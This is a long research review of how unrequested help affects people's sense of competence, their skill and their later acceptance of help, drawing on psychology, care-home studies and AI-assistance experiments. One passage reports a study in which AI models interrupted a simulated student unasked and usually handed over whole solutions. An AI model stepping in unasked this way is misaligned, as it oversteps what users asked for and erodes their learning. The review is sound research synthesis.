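For felt ability, only the differences in the first experiment are statistically reliable on their own, so the pooled result depends heavily on that experiment. Sierksma and Brummelman also decided to pool the data after preregistering the experiments. They suggest that the online experiment found little because children were at home during the pandemic, distracted or worried, and could see themselves on the screen, which may have made them want to look good. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

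The last column may matter most in the long run. In the 2022 experiment, children could choose between easy puzzles, which they would probably get right but learn little from, and hard ones, which would teach them a lot. Children who had received help chose fewer hard ones. A child who keeps choosing this way will eventually be less skilled, even if the help itself taught her something. Helped children did not, however, give up sooner on a puzzle that, unknown to them, had no solution. Persistence was the same with or without help in both experiments that measured it.

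Two features of the design limit how far these results apply to unrequested help in general. First, an adult had apparently looked at each child's work and judged what she needed, so a child who was told she needed a hint may only be repeating that when she reports needing help. Second, the unhelped children were told they needed no help, so part of the gap in how able the children felt may come from praise in that group rather than harm in the others. The analyst's colleague gives no such verdict when he rewrites her slide, although she may well infer one.

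The second is that no group asked for help. A child who requests a hint might also feel less able after getting it. Sierksma and Brummelman recommend testing this, along with help from a classmate and help given to a whole class.

Helpers can also judge people by the group they belong to. Schneider and colleagues (1996) studied *assumptive help*, which is given on the presumption that a person needs it. According to Sierksma and Brummelman's summary, students from stigmatised groups had lower self-esteem and felt more depressed after unrequested help from someone outside the group. If a manager sends a tutorial on charts only to the employees over fifty, a fifty-five-year-old who is good at charts can infer that the manager judged her skill by her age. In the Dutch experiments, the effect of help on felt ability didn't depend on ethnicity or family income, but the samples included few children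 from minorities or poorer families, so the experiments are a weak test of Schneider's finding.

### When a helper takes over the practice

Sierksma and Brummelman took their measure of persistence from Leonard and colleagues (2021), who had found that help did reduce persistence. In that research, an adult told American children aged 4 and 5 that a task was hard and offered, "why don't I just do it for you". The children then persisted less on the next task.

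The results may differ because the younger children had an adult beside them who had just helped them, and they may have expected her to do it again. The Dutch children got their help through a computer, and the researcher was not in the room. If this is right, children can stop trying without thinking less of themselves, because waiting for help seems to work.

Avorn and Langer (1982) had nursing-home residents practise a simple jigsaw puzzle. Some had a helper who actively assisted them, while others got only encouragement. When the residents later did the puzzle alone, those who had been assisted did worse than those who had only been encouraged.

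Theories of self-threat can explain this, since the help may have convinced the residents that they could no longer do puzzles. Another possible explanation is that they got less practice. People get better at puzzles by placing pieces, and a resident places fewer when a helper places some for her. On this account, whether she resented the help, enjoyed it or asked for it makes no difference to her skill.

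### What people can do once the AI is gone

Experiments with AI test that explanation well, because in most of them people could get as much help as they wanted, whenever they wanted. In the best-known, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some with an assistant much like ordinary ChatGPT and some without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) recounts that, compared with students who had no AI, those with the assistant did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without it. A second version, with instructions designed to protect learning, improved practice results by 127 per cent and avoided most of the later harm. Both versions used GPT-4, so the difference must come from how they helped.

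In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured persistence as well as skill. In three experiments, American adults worked through fraction problems or reading-comprehension questions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any of them. Because wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

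In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent in the control group, and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11. But the comparison was unfair, because the researchers dropped people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, and someone who was bad at fractions could reach three by copying from GPT-5. In total, exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which probably left the control group stronger.

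The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of the problems and the comparison group 77, and the difference in skipping (10 per cent against 7) was no longer reliable. In the third experiment, which used reading questions, the AI group solved 76 per cent against 89 and skipped 8 per cent against 1. Performance therefore fell in all three experiments, but persistence clearly fell in only two, including the flawed first one.

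Skipping is also an ambiguous measure. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and they had just lost a tool that made the work effortless. Some may have skipped out of irritation, which could pass by the next morning. Liu and colleagues propose two other explanations, neither of which the experiments measured. People may get used to tasks taking seconds, so that ordinary effort begins to feel excessive. Or people who never struggle alone may not find out what they are capable of, in which case feeling less competent would be a cause of giving up.

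Help can also hold back professionals' learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 experienced programmers complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted half scored 4.15 points lower. They had not been reliably faster at the tasks either, because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, as screen recordings showed. The assisted programmers failed to gain a new skill rather than losing one they already had, as the analyst would if an assistant built every new kind of chart for her.

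Other trials found no loss or even a gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved people's essays without detectably changing how much they learned. In another experiment, by Contractor and Reyes, people who had been given access to AI did better on a later test without it, and most of the advantage remained after a week. The table shows how earlier access to AI affected performance without it.

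| Experiment | Participants | Tested on | Effect of earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary assistant | Nearly 1,000 students, including other groups | Mathematics | 17% lower |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 305 adults | Fractions | *d* = −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | Fractions | *d* = −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 adults | Reading | *d* = −0.42 |
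| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | A new code library | *d* = −0.74 |
| Fan and colleagues | 117 people | Knowledge gained | No detectable difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Knowledge of a new topic | *d* = +0.27 |

The largest effect comes from the smallest sample, and small samples often produce exaggerated estimates. The second experiment by Liu and colleagues is the best guide to how 15 minutes of receiving ready answers affects people who can already do the task, and the effect there was small.

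The effects over months or years are less certain. *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who had studied with AI remembered less of the material weeks later. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports much bigger losses among school pupils, from an average of 9 per cent in Chinese to 27 per cent in social sciences. But researchers didn't randomly assign those pupils to use AI, and pupils who have a chatbot do their homework may differ from their classmates in other ways that grow over the same years.

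### Answers, explanations and time alone

In several of these experiments, people given the same assistant got very different results. At the end of the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group, and the few who reported not using the AI at all solved 89 per cent. The groups had done about equally well on the first test.

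Shen and Tamkin watched how their programmers used the assistant. Four let it write everything, finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven asked it only conceptual questions, fixed their own errors and averaged 65 per cent. Two let it write the code, then asked it questions about that code, and averaged 86 per cent. The groups were so small that these averages are only suggestive. Contractor and Reyes saw a similar pattern. People who had used AI to explain ideas gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had it.

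People chose how to use the assistant, so curiosity or diligence might explain both the questions they asked and the scores they got. The school experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers chose which assistant each student got, so it provides the strongest evidence that the kind of help affects skill. The difference between answers and hints seems to matter a good deal for skill, although it hardly affected how able the Dutch children felt.

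Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to pin down what hints preserve. They had 124 adults put six objects in order by following a set of logical rules, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. In the middle phase, those with access could click to reveal the position of one object, at a small cost to their earnings. For each puzzle, the researchers calculated how much of the time a person had worked unaided:

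solo share = time before the first request ÷ total time on the puzzle

Someone who thinks for 90 seconds, asks for help and finishes at 120 seconds has a solo share of 0.75, while someone who never asks has a solo share of 1. The researchers then estimated how much each person's ability had changed, using a statistical model that treats speed and accuracy as imperfect signs of ability. People with a higher solo share improved more. Once the model accounted for solo share and initial ability, the number of help requests made no detectable difference.

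This suggests that asking for help does little harm to someone who has already worked hard on the problem. But people chose their own solo share, and the randomised part of the experiment gave much less clear results. Everyone got better with practice. Speed at placing objects correctly rose by 1.95 objects a minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help, but these differences were not statistically significant. Accuracy in the last phase was the same in all three groups.

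### Do people notice that they are learning less?

There is some evidence that people notice when help reduces how much they learn. The programmers who worked without AI reported learning more than the assisted programmers did, and they had in fact learned more. The assisted programmers found the tasks easier, but both groups found the quiz about equally hard.

On the other hand, results achieved with help are a poor guide to results without it. When Wu, Belem and colleagues used people's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last one, they overestimated the speed of those who had used AI and underestimated that of those who hadn't. A manager who judges the analyst by her assisted slides would likewise overestimate her unassisted ability. If the analyst judges herself by those slides, she may feel more competent without becoming more skilled, the reverse of what happened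 to the children with their puzzles.

People who realize that too much help is bad for them may still keep asking for it. In a chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, players said that too much help would hold them back, but their requests for help more than doubled over 12 weeks.

### Requested answers and unrequested alerts

That experiment comes closer than any other to comparing requested with unrequested AI help. It involved 216 chess club members, about half of them aged 18 or under, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. They played training games against a chess program set to their level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* explains that every player got automatic alerts in important positions. The alerts signaled that there was an optimal move but didn't reveal it. After the player moved, the program either confirmed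 that the move was optimal or showed the optimal one. Half of the players, chosen at random, also had a button they could press at any time to see the best move.

Players who got only the alerts, which they hadn't asked for, improved by 64 per cent. Players who also had the button to ask for help improved by 30 per cent, less than half as much. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* adds that the gap remained in tests some weeks after the training ended.

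INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, written by one of the researchers, traces the loss to requests for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Revealing a move that was obvious or far beyond the player did little harm. Players with the button also completed 24 per cent fewer training games, so some of the gap may come from playing less rather than learning less from each game. Many said that using the button made them feel they had accomplished less. Stronger players were no better protected than beginners, but players who had spent more hours on chess before the experiment lost less.

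The experiment shows that giving people control over help can leave them less skilled when the help consists of answers. It doesn't show that unrequested help is better for skill than requested help, because both groups got the alerts, and the alerts differed from the button in what they revealed as well as in who started them. It also can't show whether the alerts helped at all, because no group trained without AI.

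Limiting access doesn't always protect people either. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarises an experiment in which students preparing for an exam learned more if they had free access to an AI tutor than if their access was restricted. The restricted students asked many questions as soon as they got access, which seemed to disrupt their reading, while the others asked short questions as they went along. The gains were mostly among students who knew little about the subject and those who were good at managing their own work.

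In these experiments, people asked for nearly all the help that reduced their skill, by typing a question or pressing a button, and most presumably welcomed it. If the analyst asks an assistant for every chart this year, she may be as out of practice by December as if it had drawn them all unprompted. A rule that helpers should wait to be asked would not prevent this. The rule has some value because it protects her freedom to refuse help, but people often accept help that leaves them with less practice.

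### What unrequested AI help might add

An assistant that doesn't wait to be asked could make the loss worse by helping people who would otherwise have worked alone. In the puzzle experiment by Wu, Belem and colleagues, 33 of the 82 people with access to AI never used it. In the second fractions experiment, the people who reported not using AI performed best. They may already have been better at fractions or keener, but they also got the practice. If the assistant had shown every answer as soon as the problem appeared, everyone would have received help.

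Each piece of help could also do more damage when it is unrequested. To ask a question, a person has to work out what she doesn't understand, and Shen and Tamkin saw programmers rereading the instructions and rewording their questions before sending them. They expect AI agents and automatic code completion, which don't require users to compose a question, to harm knowledge more, but they didn't test this. Early help also reduces the solo share. If an assistant steps in 20 seconds into a two-minute puzzle, the share falls to 0.17 (20 of 120 seconds), however long the person would have been willing to think.

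AI models have tended to help too readily when left to decide for themselves. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, watch a simulated student work through problems in mathematics, code and brain teasers, with the option to interrupt once. On average, the models interrupted in 90 per cent of cases, after seeing less than a fifth of the student's reasoning. People given the same role, but only for brain teasers, interrupted later and less often, and they tended to give hints, while the models tended to give the whole solution. The interruptions raised the student's success on the problem at hand by about 20 percentage points but didn't reliably help it with a new problem of the same kind. The student was itself an AI model, so the study doesn't directly show how such help affects human learning. But the results suggest that an assistant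 without careful instructions will give unrequested help as whole solutions, the form that seems worst for skill.

Unrequested help does not always reduce skill. Students who received automatic hints from the logic tutor Deep Thought later worked faster without them. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a five-week experiment in physics classes in which 121 students had to use an AI system's recommendations. Weak students improved when they got hints from the AI (*d* = 0.67), while average students got worse with ordinary answers from a workbook (*d* = −0.54). The strongest students gained nothing and became worse at directing their own learning (*d* = −0.48). In a separate experiment, strong students did benefit from help they could request whenever they liked. This makes sense because a hint can help a student who is struggling but interrupt one who is about to solve the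 problem.

These studies don't isolate the effect of not asking for help, because requested and unrequested help differed in content, amount or timing. An experiment could remove most of these differences with a *yoked* design, which pairs people up. One group would learn a skill, such as making charts, with an AI that helped only when they asked. Each person in a second group would be paired at random with someone in the first and would get the same kind of help, on the same problem and after the same number of seconds, without asking. A third group would learn without help. Everyone would then predict their score on a test, to measure how competent they felt, and take the test without AI, to measure their skill. They would do both on the day they learned the skill and again a month later.

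Let *N*, *R* and *U* be the average test scores with no help, requested help and unrequested help. Then *N* − *R* is how much requested help lowers scores, and *R* − *U* is how much further they fall when the help is unrequested. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a further fall of *d* = 0.2, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,200 in all, about as many as Liu and colleagues recruited for their three experiments combined. Researchers would have to run it once with answers and once with hints, since the results could easily differ.

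One drawback of pairing is that a person who asks for help is usually stuck, while her partner may be doing well when the same help arrives. If *U* turned out lower than *R*, bad timing might be the reason. To test this, a fourth group could get unrequested help only when the software predicted that they were stuck. If they scored the same as people who had asked, the request would have mattered only because it told the helper when to step in.

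A simpler trial would estimate the effect of proactive assistants as people actually use them. Half the participants would have an assistant that waited to be asked, and half would have the same assistant but it could step in unasked. The trial would not equalise how much help the two groups got. If people with the proactive version learned less in this trial, but *R* and *U* were equal in the paired experiment, the harm would come from getting more help and practising less. Making the assistant ask permission first would reduce that harm only if people said no, and the chess players seldom held back from pressing a button they knew was bad for them.

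## Does unrequested help make people refuse help later, or depend on it?

After the overnight rewrite, the analyst might tell her colleague that she will do her own slides from now on, or she might leave the next deck half finished because she expects him to finish it. Someone who warns against unrequested help could predict either, but the predictions conflict, because she would use less help than before in the first case and more in the second.

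### When the theories expect each outcome

Most theories of why help hurts allow for at least one of these outcomes, under conditions that differ from theory to theory:

| Theory | She refuses the next offer if | She waits for help next time if |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to self-esteem | She feels threatened but thinks she can improve | She feels threatened and thinks she can't improve |
| Reactance | The help took away a choice that matters to her | Not predicted |
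| Self-determination | She lost autonomy but is still confident | She lost her confidence too |
| Attribution | Not predicted | She concludes that she lacks ability |
| Indebtedness | She still owes a favour she can't repay | Not predicted |
| Learning from results | Earlier help was mostly useless | Waiting has worked better than doing it herself |

The last row does not depend on hurt feelings. Psychologists who study *operant conditioning* hold that people repeat behaviour that has been followed by something they like. If the analyst has twice left a slide unfinished and found it finished the next morning, she has a reason to leave the third one unfinished, even if she feels able to finish it herself.

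Reactance should also be limited to the freedom under threat. If the colleague promises never to touch her slides again without asking, she has that freedom back, so the theory doesn't predict that she will refuse when he later offers to check her figures.

To test any of this, researchers have to decide what counts as refusing help. The analyst can turn down the current offer, say that she would turn down the next one, or use less help some weeks later, and she can do one of these without the others. She might decline on Tuesday because the chart is already done, say on Wednesday that she never wants help again, and be asking for it by the end of the month. Bar-Or and Meyer's novices said they weren't interested in more unrequested advice, but nobody checked whether they turned it down the following week.

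### Choosing the opposite of what the expert advised

The clearest evidence of refusal is about the help being offered at the time, rather than later help. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) reports four experiments in which American students received unrequested advice about products they had already looked at.

In the first, 130 students compared four recipes for a granola bar. One recipe, C, tasted better and had fewer calories than another, B. The students then read a recommendation for or against one of these two, either from a health magazine or from a stranger who had taken part in a taste test at a shopping mall. When the magazine recommended C, 71 per cent of students chose it, compared with 93 per cent when the magazine strongly advised against it. The students advised against C also found the decision harder and were much less satisfied with it (4.7 on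 a ten-point scale, compared with 8.8). The stranger's advice made no reliable difference.

Those percentages are rough because only about 16 students read each version, but the later experiments had similar results. In one, half of 90 students believed they might receive the bars they chose, while the others believed they might receive a bar picked at random. After the magazine advised against C, 95 per cent of the first group picked it, compared with 44 per cent of the second. Reactance theory predicts this difference because the advice could threaten only the first group's freedom to choose.

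In another experiment, 119 students filled in a questionnaire about how strongly they resent rules and restrictions. Among students who resented them more than most, 79 per cent chose C after the magazine advised against it. Only 36 per cent of the rest did, so many of them seem to have followed the advice. Because these reactions almost exactly cancelled out, about 58 per cent of all the students chose C whether the magazine had recommended it or warned against it. A researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that the advice did nothing. Ninety-nine students who chose between cars showed a similar split between those who resented restrictions more and those who resented them less.

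*Pushing Reactance Theory*, based on a web experiment with 955 people, also found that the process described by reactance theory explained responses to advice better than the alternatives did.

But all the advice that Fitzsimons and Lehmann gave was unrequested, so their experiments can't show that students would have taken the same warning better if they had asked for it. They also had no group without advice, so it's hard to say how many students would have chosen C anyway. And the backlash came only when the advice contradicted what the students could see for themselves. In his original account of the theory, Brehm suggested that people may also resist being told to do what they already want to do. For example, a Mr Smith who usually likes to play golf on Sundays might lose interest when his wife tells him he has to. Fitzsimons and Lehmann suspected that Brehm was right but didn't test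 the idea. If he was, the analyst could resent a rewrite even if it was exactly what she had planned.

The experiments ended after one choice, so they don't show whether students would have ignored the magazine the next time. The closest evidence comes from Fitzsimons's earlier research on shops. When the product that consumers wanted most was out of stock, they became 53 per cent more likely to go to a different shop on their next shopping trip. Even when the missing product was the one they would have considered last, the increase was 24 per cent. This suggests that losing a choice can affect later behaviour, but the research did not test offers of help.

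### Reasons for turning colleagues down

People turn down help at work for reasons besides resentment. In *Negative Beliefs About Accepting Coworker Help*, Thompson and Bolino (2018) asked 238 employees in various industries why they would or wouldn't accept a co-worker's help, according to HSMAI's *Why We Don’t Let Coworkers Help Us, Even When We Need It*. Five beliefs stood out: that accepting help makes you look bad, that you will have to return the favour, that it is better to rely on yourself, that co-workers have selfish motives, and that they won't do the job well.

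Employees who held these beliefs more strongly were less likely to receive help from co-workers and supervisors. They also performed worse, were less creative and had a poorer reputation with their supervisors. The belief that accepting help looks bad may be mistaken, since supervisors thought better of employees who accepted it (InPsych, *Accepting help from colleagues*, 2018).

Thompson and Bolino's results could mean that a few bad experiences with unrequested help put people off help for years, but there are other possible explanations. For example, an employee who does poor work may get few offers of help and then decide that she prefers to rely on herself. To find out whether the rewrite changes the analyst's beliefs, researchers would have to measure those beliefs before and after it.

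Two of the five beliefs are about the helper, and Hetrick and Mitchell (2020), in *Help Not Wanted! Examining Factors that Influence Help Acceptance*, also found that the helper matters. In their experiment, how well the helper performed and how political he seemed affected whether people accepted help, because both changed how willing they were to be in his debt. Their need for help also affected that willingness, but need did not influence acceptance through it. So the analyst might turn down help from a colleague who makes poor slides, even when she is desperate.

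### Useless offers and false alarms

If most of a helper's offers have been useless, people have good reason to pay less attention to the next one. Alarms have the same problem, known as the *cry-wolf effect*. After enough false alarms, people respond more slowly to a real one or not at all.

An analyst who ignores an assistant because it is usually wrong should start listening again once it is usually right. If her response is instead reactance, because she feels that the assistant is taking over her work, she may resent it more as it improves. The granola-bar experiments hint at the same difference. Students disregarded the stranger from the mall, whose opinion they had little reason to value, but did the opposite of what the magazine advised.

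False alarms are hard to avoid even in carefully designed software. When the logic tutor Deep Thought predicted that students in the control group needed help, it was wrong about 38 per cent of the time. Whether a student should ignore such a tutor depends on how much time its hints save or waste. Suppose a useful hint saves her ten minutes and a useless one wastes two. Over 100 hints, of which 62 are useful, she saves 620 minutes and loses 76, so she should keep reading them. If a useful hint saved only one minute, she would save 62 minutes and lose 76, so ignoring the hints would make sense.

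A modest loss of patience could also add up. As an illustration, with numbers that don't come from any study, suppose that the analyst accepts 80 per cent of an assistant's offers at first, and that each unwanted offer lowers her acceptance rate by a twentieth of its current level. After *n* unwanted offers, the rate is

*a* = 0.80 × 0.95ⁿ

One unwanted offer lowers her chance of accepting the next from 80 to 76 per cent, which she would hardly notice. After ten unwanted offers it is 48 per cent, and after twenty, 29 per cent. If the assistant then improved until every offer was useful, she would still turn down about seven in ten.

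The result depends heavily on whether welcome offers restore some of her willingness to accept help. If unwanted and welcome offers alternate, and each welcome one raises her acceptance rate by 3 per cent of its current level, the rate after twenty offers is 64 per cent. Real people may not follow either curve, since some would switch the assistant off after three unwanted offers and others would get used to it.

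The example does show why an experiment with a single offer could miss the problem. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 76 per cent after one offer, a researcher would need nearly 1,700 people in each group. Detecting a fall to 29 per cent after twenty unwanted offers would take fewer than 20 people in each group, but they would have to stay long enough to receive all twenty.

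### Care homes that reward dependence

The best-known evidence for dependence comes from care homes. In the 1980s, the German psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues observed residents of American and German homes in five studies, which Lukas reviews in a German dissertation on nursing care. Observers watched residents for three minutes at a time and recorded whether they washed, dressed or ate by themselves, and whether others encouraged them to do so or to accept help.

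In one American home, residents acted independently in 66 per cent of the observations of personal care and dependently in only 10 per cent. Staff gave no response in half of the observations, encouraged dependence in 30 per cent and encouraged independence in 11 per cent.

Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, observed moment-to-moment interactions between 17 staff members and 36 residents over 23 days. When a resident acted dependently, staff most often responded by helping. When a resident did something for herself, staff were about three times as likely to encourage dependence as to encourage independence. For example, a woman might start washing her face, and the nurse would take the flannel and finish the job.

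Baltes called the result *learned dependency*. She distinguished it from Martin Seligman's *learned helplessness*, in which people give up because nothing they do makes a difference. In her account, what residents do matters a great deal, because being helpless reliably brings company and attention, which are scarce in a care home, while buttoning their own cardigans usually brings neither. Staff may not have meant to encourage dependence. Adults politely take no notice when another adult washes her own face, and praising her for it could be insulting.

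Most of this help seems to have been unrequested. In one of the Berlin studies, more than 80 per cent of residents' dependent behaviour was doing what someone else had told them to do. Residents rarely demanded help, and they often carried on by themselves when the other person left.

*The distinctiveness of human aging II* cites this work in arguing that staff may create needs in residents who didn't have them. The observations are good evidence that staff gave help without much regard to what residents could do, but weaker evidence that the help made residents dependent.

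One problem is that observers counted accepting help as dependent behaviour, so a resident who could wash herself counted as dependent while she let a nurse do it. Some of the link between help and dependence is therefore true by definition.

Another problem for the theory is that residents didn't seem to become more dependent over time. Baltes and colleagues observed residents of one American home in three periods over six months, and the residents' behaviour hardly changed. It also didn't differ between people who had lived there for a few months and those who had been there for years. If staff were gradually teaching residents to be dependent, the long-stay residents should have been more dependent. However, the most dependent residents may have died sooner, or newcomers may have learned what was expected of them within weeks, before they were observed. Baltes and colleagues themselves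 called for studies that follow the same people for longer.

The theory also has to explain why residents did so much for themselves when doing so brought so little response. The researchers suggested that each step in a routine rewards the one before, so washing leads to applying face cream, which leads to combing one's hair. People may also like doing things themselves, which would limit how much dependence a helper can teach them.

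Not all dependence is bad for people, either. Baltes pointed out that an old woman might hand over her paperwork to save her energy for reading. Baltes was worried because staff encouraged every kind of dependence, including the kinds that residents would rather have avoided.

### What happens when carers do less

Experiments that change how staff behave are a better test of whether help causes dependence. Baltes, Neumann and Zank trained carers from two Berlin care homes and a geriatric clinic in 1994. Over ten group sessions, the carers learned about ageing, communication and how to change behaviour. Each then helped one resident relearn a task such as shaving, and reviewed videos of their sessions with a supervisor. The researchers observed 14 carers who had the training and 13 who didn't, for six weeks before the training and six weeks after.

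Trained carers encouraged dependence less often and independence more often than untrained carers did, and their residents did more for themselves. Dependence fell when the help changed, which is the strongest evidence that some of it was a response to the help. But the trained carers had also taught the residents, so it isn't clear how much would have changed if they had just stopped taking over.

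Larger trials in the Netherlands have been less encouraging, although care there has room for improvement. Dutch nurses helped with residents' daily activities or took them over more than 95 per cent of the time, instead of watching and stepping in when necessary, according to observations cited in *Process-evaluation alongside a cluster-randomized trial examining the effectiveness of the 'SELF-program'* (Bleijlevens, de Man-van Ginkel and colleagues, 2026). Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues studied morning care for 55 people with dementia and found that staff took over tasks regardless of what each resident could do (*The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, 2019).

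The SELF programme trained nurses to encourage residents to do more for themselves. *Effectiveness of the 'SELF-program' on nurses' activity encouragement behavior* (2024) describes a randomised trial of it on 28 wards, with 287 nurses and 241 residents. According to a questionnaire, the trained nurses encouraged activity more than the other nurses did, by a standardised difference of 0.53 after three months and 0.38 after nine. Their residents seemed to lose independence slightly more slowly (0.25 after three months and 0.29 after six), but the differences were not statistically significant. Nurses attended about 60 per cent of the sessions on average, and Bleijlevens and colleagues report that some kept doing things for residents because they were short of time, staff or motivation. It is therefore unclear whether less help makes little difference to residents or whether they didn't get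 much less of it.

*Effectiveness Of A Staff Training Program To Stimulate Physical Activity In Homecare* (Metzelthin, Rooijackers and colleagues, 2021) found no benefit from similar training for people who still live at home. The study followed 264 clients of ten home-care teams for a year. Clients of the five trained teams were no more active, functioned no better and fell no less often than clients of the other five. But the training also did not reliably make staff more confident that they could encourage independence, so it may have changed the care too little for an effect to show.

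People get different rewards in an office. The analyst has other people to talk to, and her manager is more likely to praise her for a good slide than for an unfinished one. But she could still learn to wait for help because it gets her a finished slide, and an assistant with no deadlines of its own can provide one every night.

### Following people for longer

Very few of these studies followed people who received unrequested help to see how they used help weeks later. The granola-bar experiments measured a single choice, and Thompson and Bolino measured beliefs. The Dutch trials lasted for months but tracked how well residents managed, not how often they accepted or sought help. The chess players asked for more and more help over the weeks, but this is weak evidence about the effects of unrequested help.

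A study that could settle the question would run for about seven months and randomly assign office workers who had never used a proactive assistant to five groups. In one group, the assistant would wait to be asked. In two groups, it would offer help and wait for the worker to accept, and in the other two, it would do the work without asking. In each pair, the assistant's help would be useful nine times in ten for one group and six times in ten for the other.

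After six months, everyone would spend a final month with the same assistant, whose offers would be useful nine times in ten. That month would include some standard tasks on which the researchers already knew whether each person needed help. They would count how often people turned down help they needed, and how often they waited for help with things they had done alone before the study. Once a week the assistant would be unavailable, so the researchers could see whether people got on with their work or put it off. Every month, they would also ask people whether they would accept the next offer, and compare the answers with what people then did.

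If useless offers put people off, the groups with the less accurate assistant should turn down more good offers at first, then accept more as they notice the assistant improving. If reactance causes the refusals, people whose assistant acted without asking should refuse more, however accurate it was, at least until they trust that they have a choice again. If people learn to wait for help, those whose assistant finished the most work for them should leave the most undone on the days without an assistant.

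The study would need nearly 2,000 people in all to detect a small difference between any two groups as reliably as the paired experiment on skill would. The analysis would have to include anyone who switched the assistant off, because that is the clearest way to refuse help. Before the study begins, the researchers should also measure how much people resent restrictions. If the more resentful half learned to refuse help while the other half learned to wait for it, the average amount of help people used might not change, just as the magazine's warning did not change the average choice of granola bar.

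## Do people react to AI help as they do to human help?

According to the theories about debt and attribution, the analyst would have less reason to mind if she learned that an AI assistant, rather than her colleague, had rewritten slide six, especially if it edited everyone's slides. She also wouldn't have to wonder whether it looked down on her or wanted her promotion.

There are also reasons to think she would mind more. A colleague who gives up an evening shows that he cares about her, and she can fix one of his charts next month and feel like his equal again, but she can't return the favor to software. Being outdone by a machine may also sting, especially if she wonders how many analysts the firm will still need. Or it may hardly matter whether the help comes from a person or a machine. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people apply social rules such as reciprocity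 even to computers.

### ChatGPT and a colleague called Taylor

Harari and Amir (2025) directly compared AI and human helpers in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*. They asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation on a consulting team. The helper was either ChatGPT or Taylor, a colleague who wrote through Microsoft Teams. Some participants read that a message from the helper popped up, offering to work on ideas for the next meeting if they uploaded the data. Others read that they had asked for this help and the helper had agreed in a friendly way.

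Participants then rated statements about self-threat, such as whether the helper made them question their competence, and about their willingness to accept the help. The table shows the averages on scales from 1 to 7, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Helper | Help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Requested | 1.83 (0.94) | 6.24 (0.63) |
| Taylor | Unrequested | 2.83 (1.46) | 5.46 (1.18) |
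| ChatGPT | Requested | 2.37 (1.22) | 5.43 (1.33) |
| ChatGPT | Unrequested | 2.70 (1.50) | 4.91 (1.67) |

The ratings were more spread out in some groups than in others, so the standardised difference needs a standard deviation that combines both groups:

*d* for Taylor = (2.83 − 1.83) ÷ √((0.94² + 1.46²) ÷ 2) = 1.00 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 0.81

*d* for ChatGPT = (2.70 − 2.37) ÷ √((1.22² + 1.50²) ÷ 2) = 0.33 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.24

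Whether people had asked for help therefore mattered a lot when Taylor was the helper and only a little when ChatGPT was. Unrequested help was about equally threatening from either helper, but requested help was more threatening from ChatGPT than from Taylor (*d* ≈ 0.5). So the smaller effect for ChatGPT doesn't mean that people mind unrequested help less when it comes from an AI.

This casts some doubt on the idea that people can take help from a machine without feeling judged. Harari and Amir suggest that a colleague's help is less threatening because asking for favours is part of normal give and take, which doesn't carry over to ChatGPT. But they didn't measure reciprocity, and there are other possible explanations. One of the five statements about threat concerned losing status by using the helper's ideas. Someone might agree with it because her colleagues look down on people who use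 ChatGPT, even if she has no doubts about her own ability. Another statement was that the helper "makes me anxious", and some participants may have been anxious about uploading their firm's data.

Whether help came from Taylor or ChatGPT affected participants' willingness to accept it about as much as whether they had asked for it. Compared with help they had requested from Taylor, they were 0.81 points less willing to accept requested help from ChatGPT and 0.78 points less willing to accept unrequested help from Taylor.

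Participants also rated how likely they would be to recommend that their company keep using the technology. For those who had read about Taylor, the technology was Microsoft Teams, so the ratings don't allow a fair comparison of the two helpers. But the average rating of Teams fell from about 80 to 73 when Taylor's message was unrequested, even though Teams had only delivered it. This suggests that irritation is a more likely reason for disliking unrequested help than doubts about one's own competence, which would give people little reason to think less of a messaging app.

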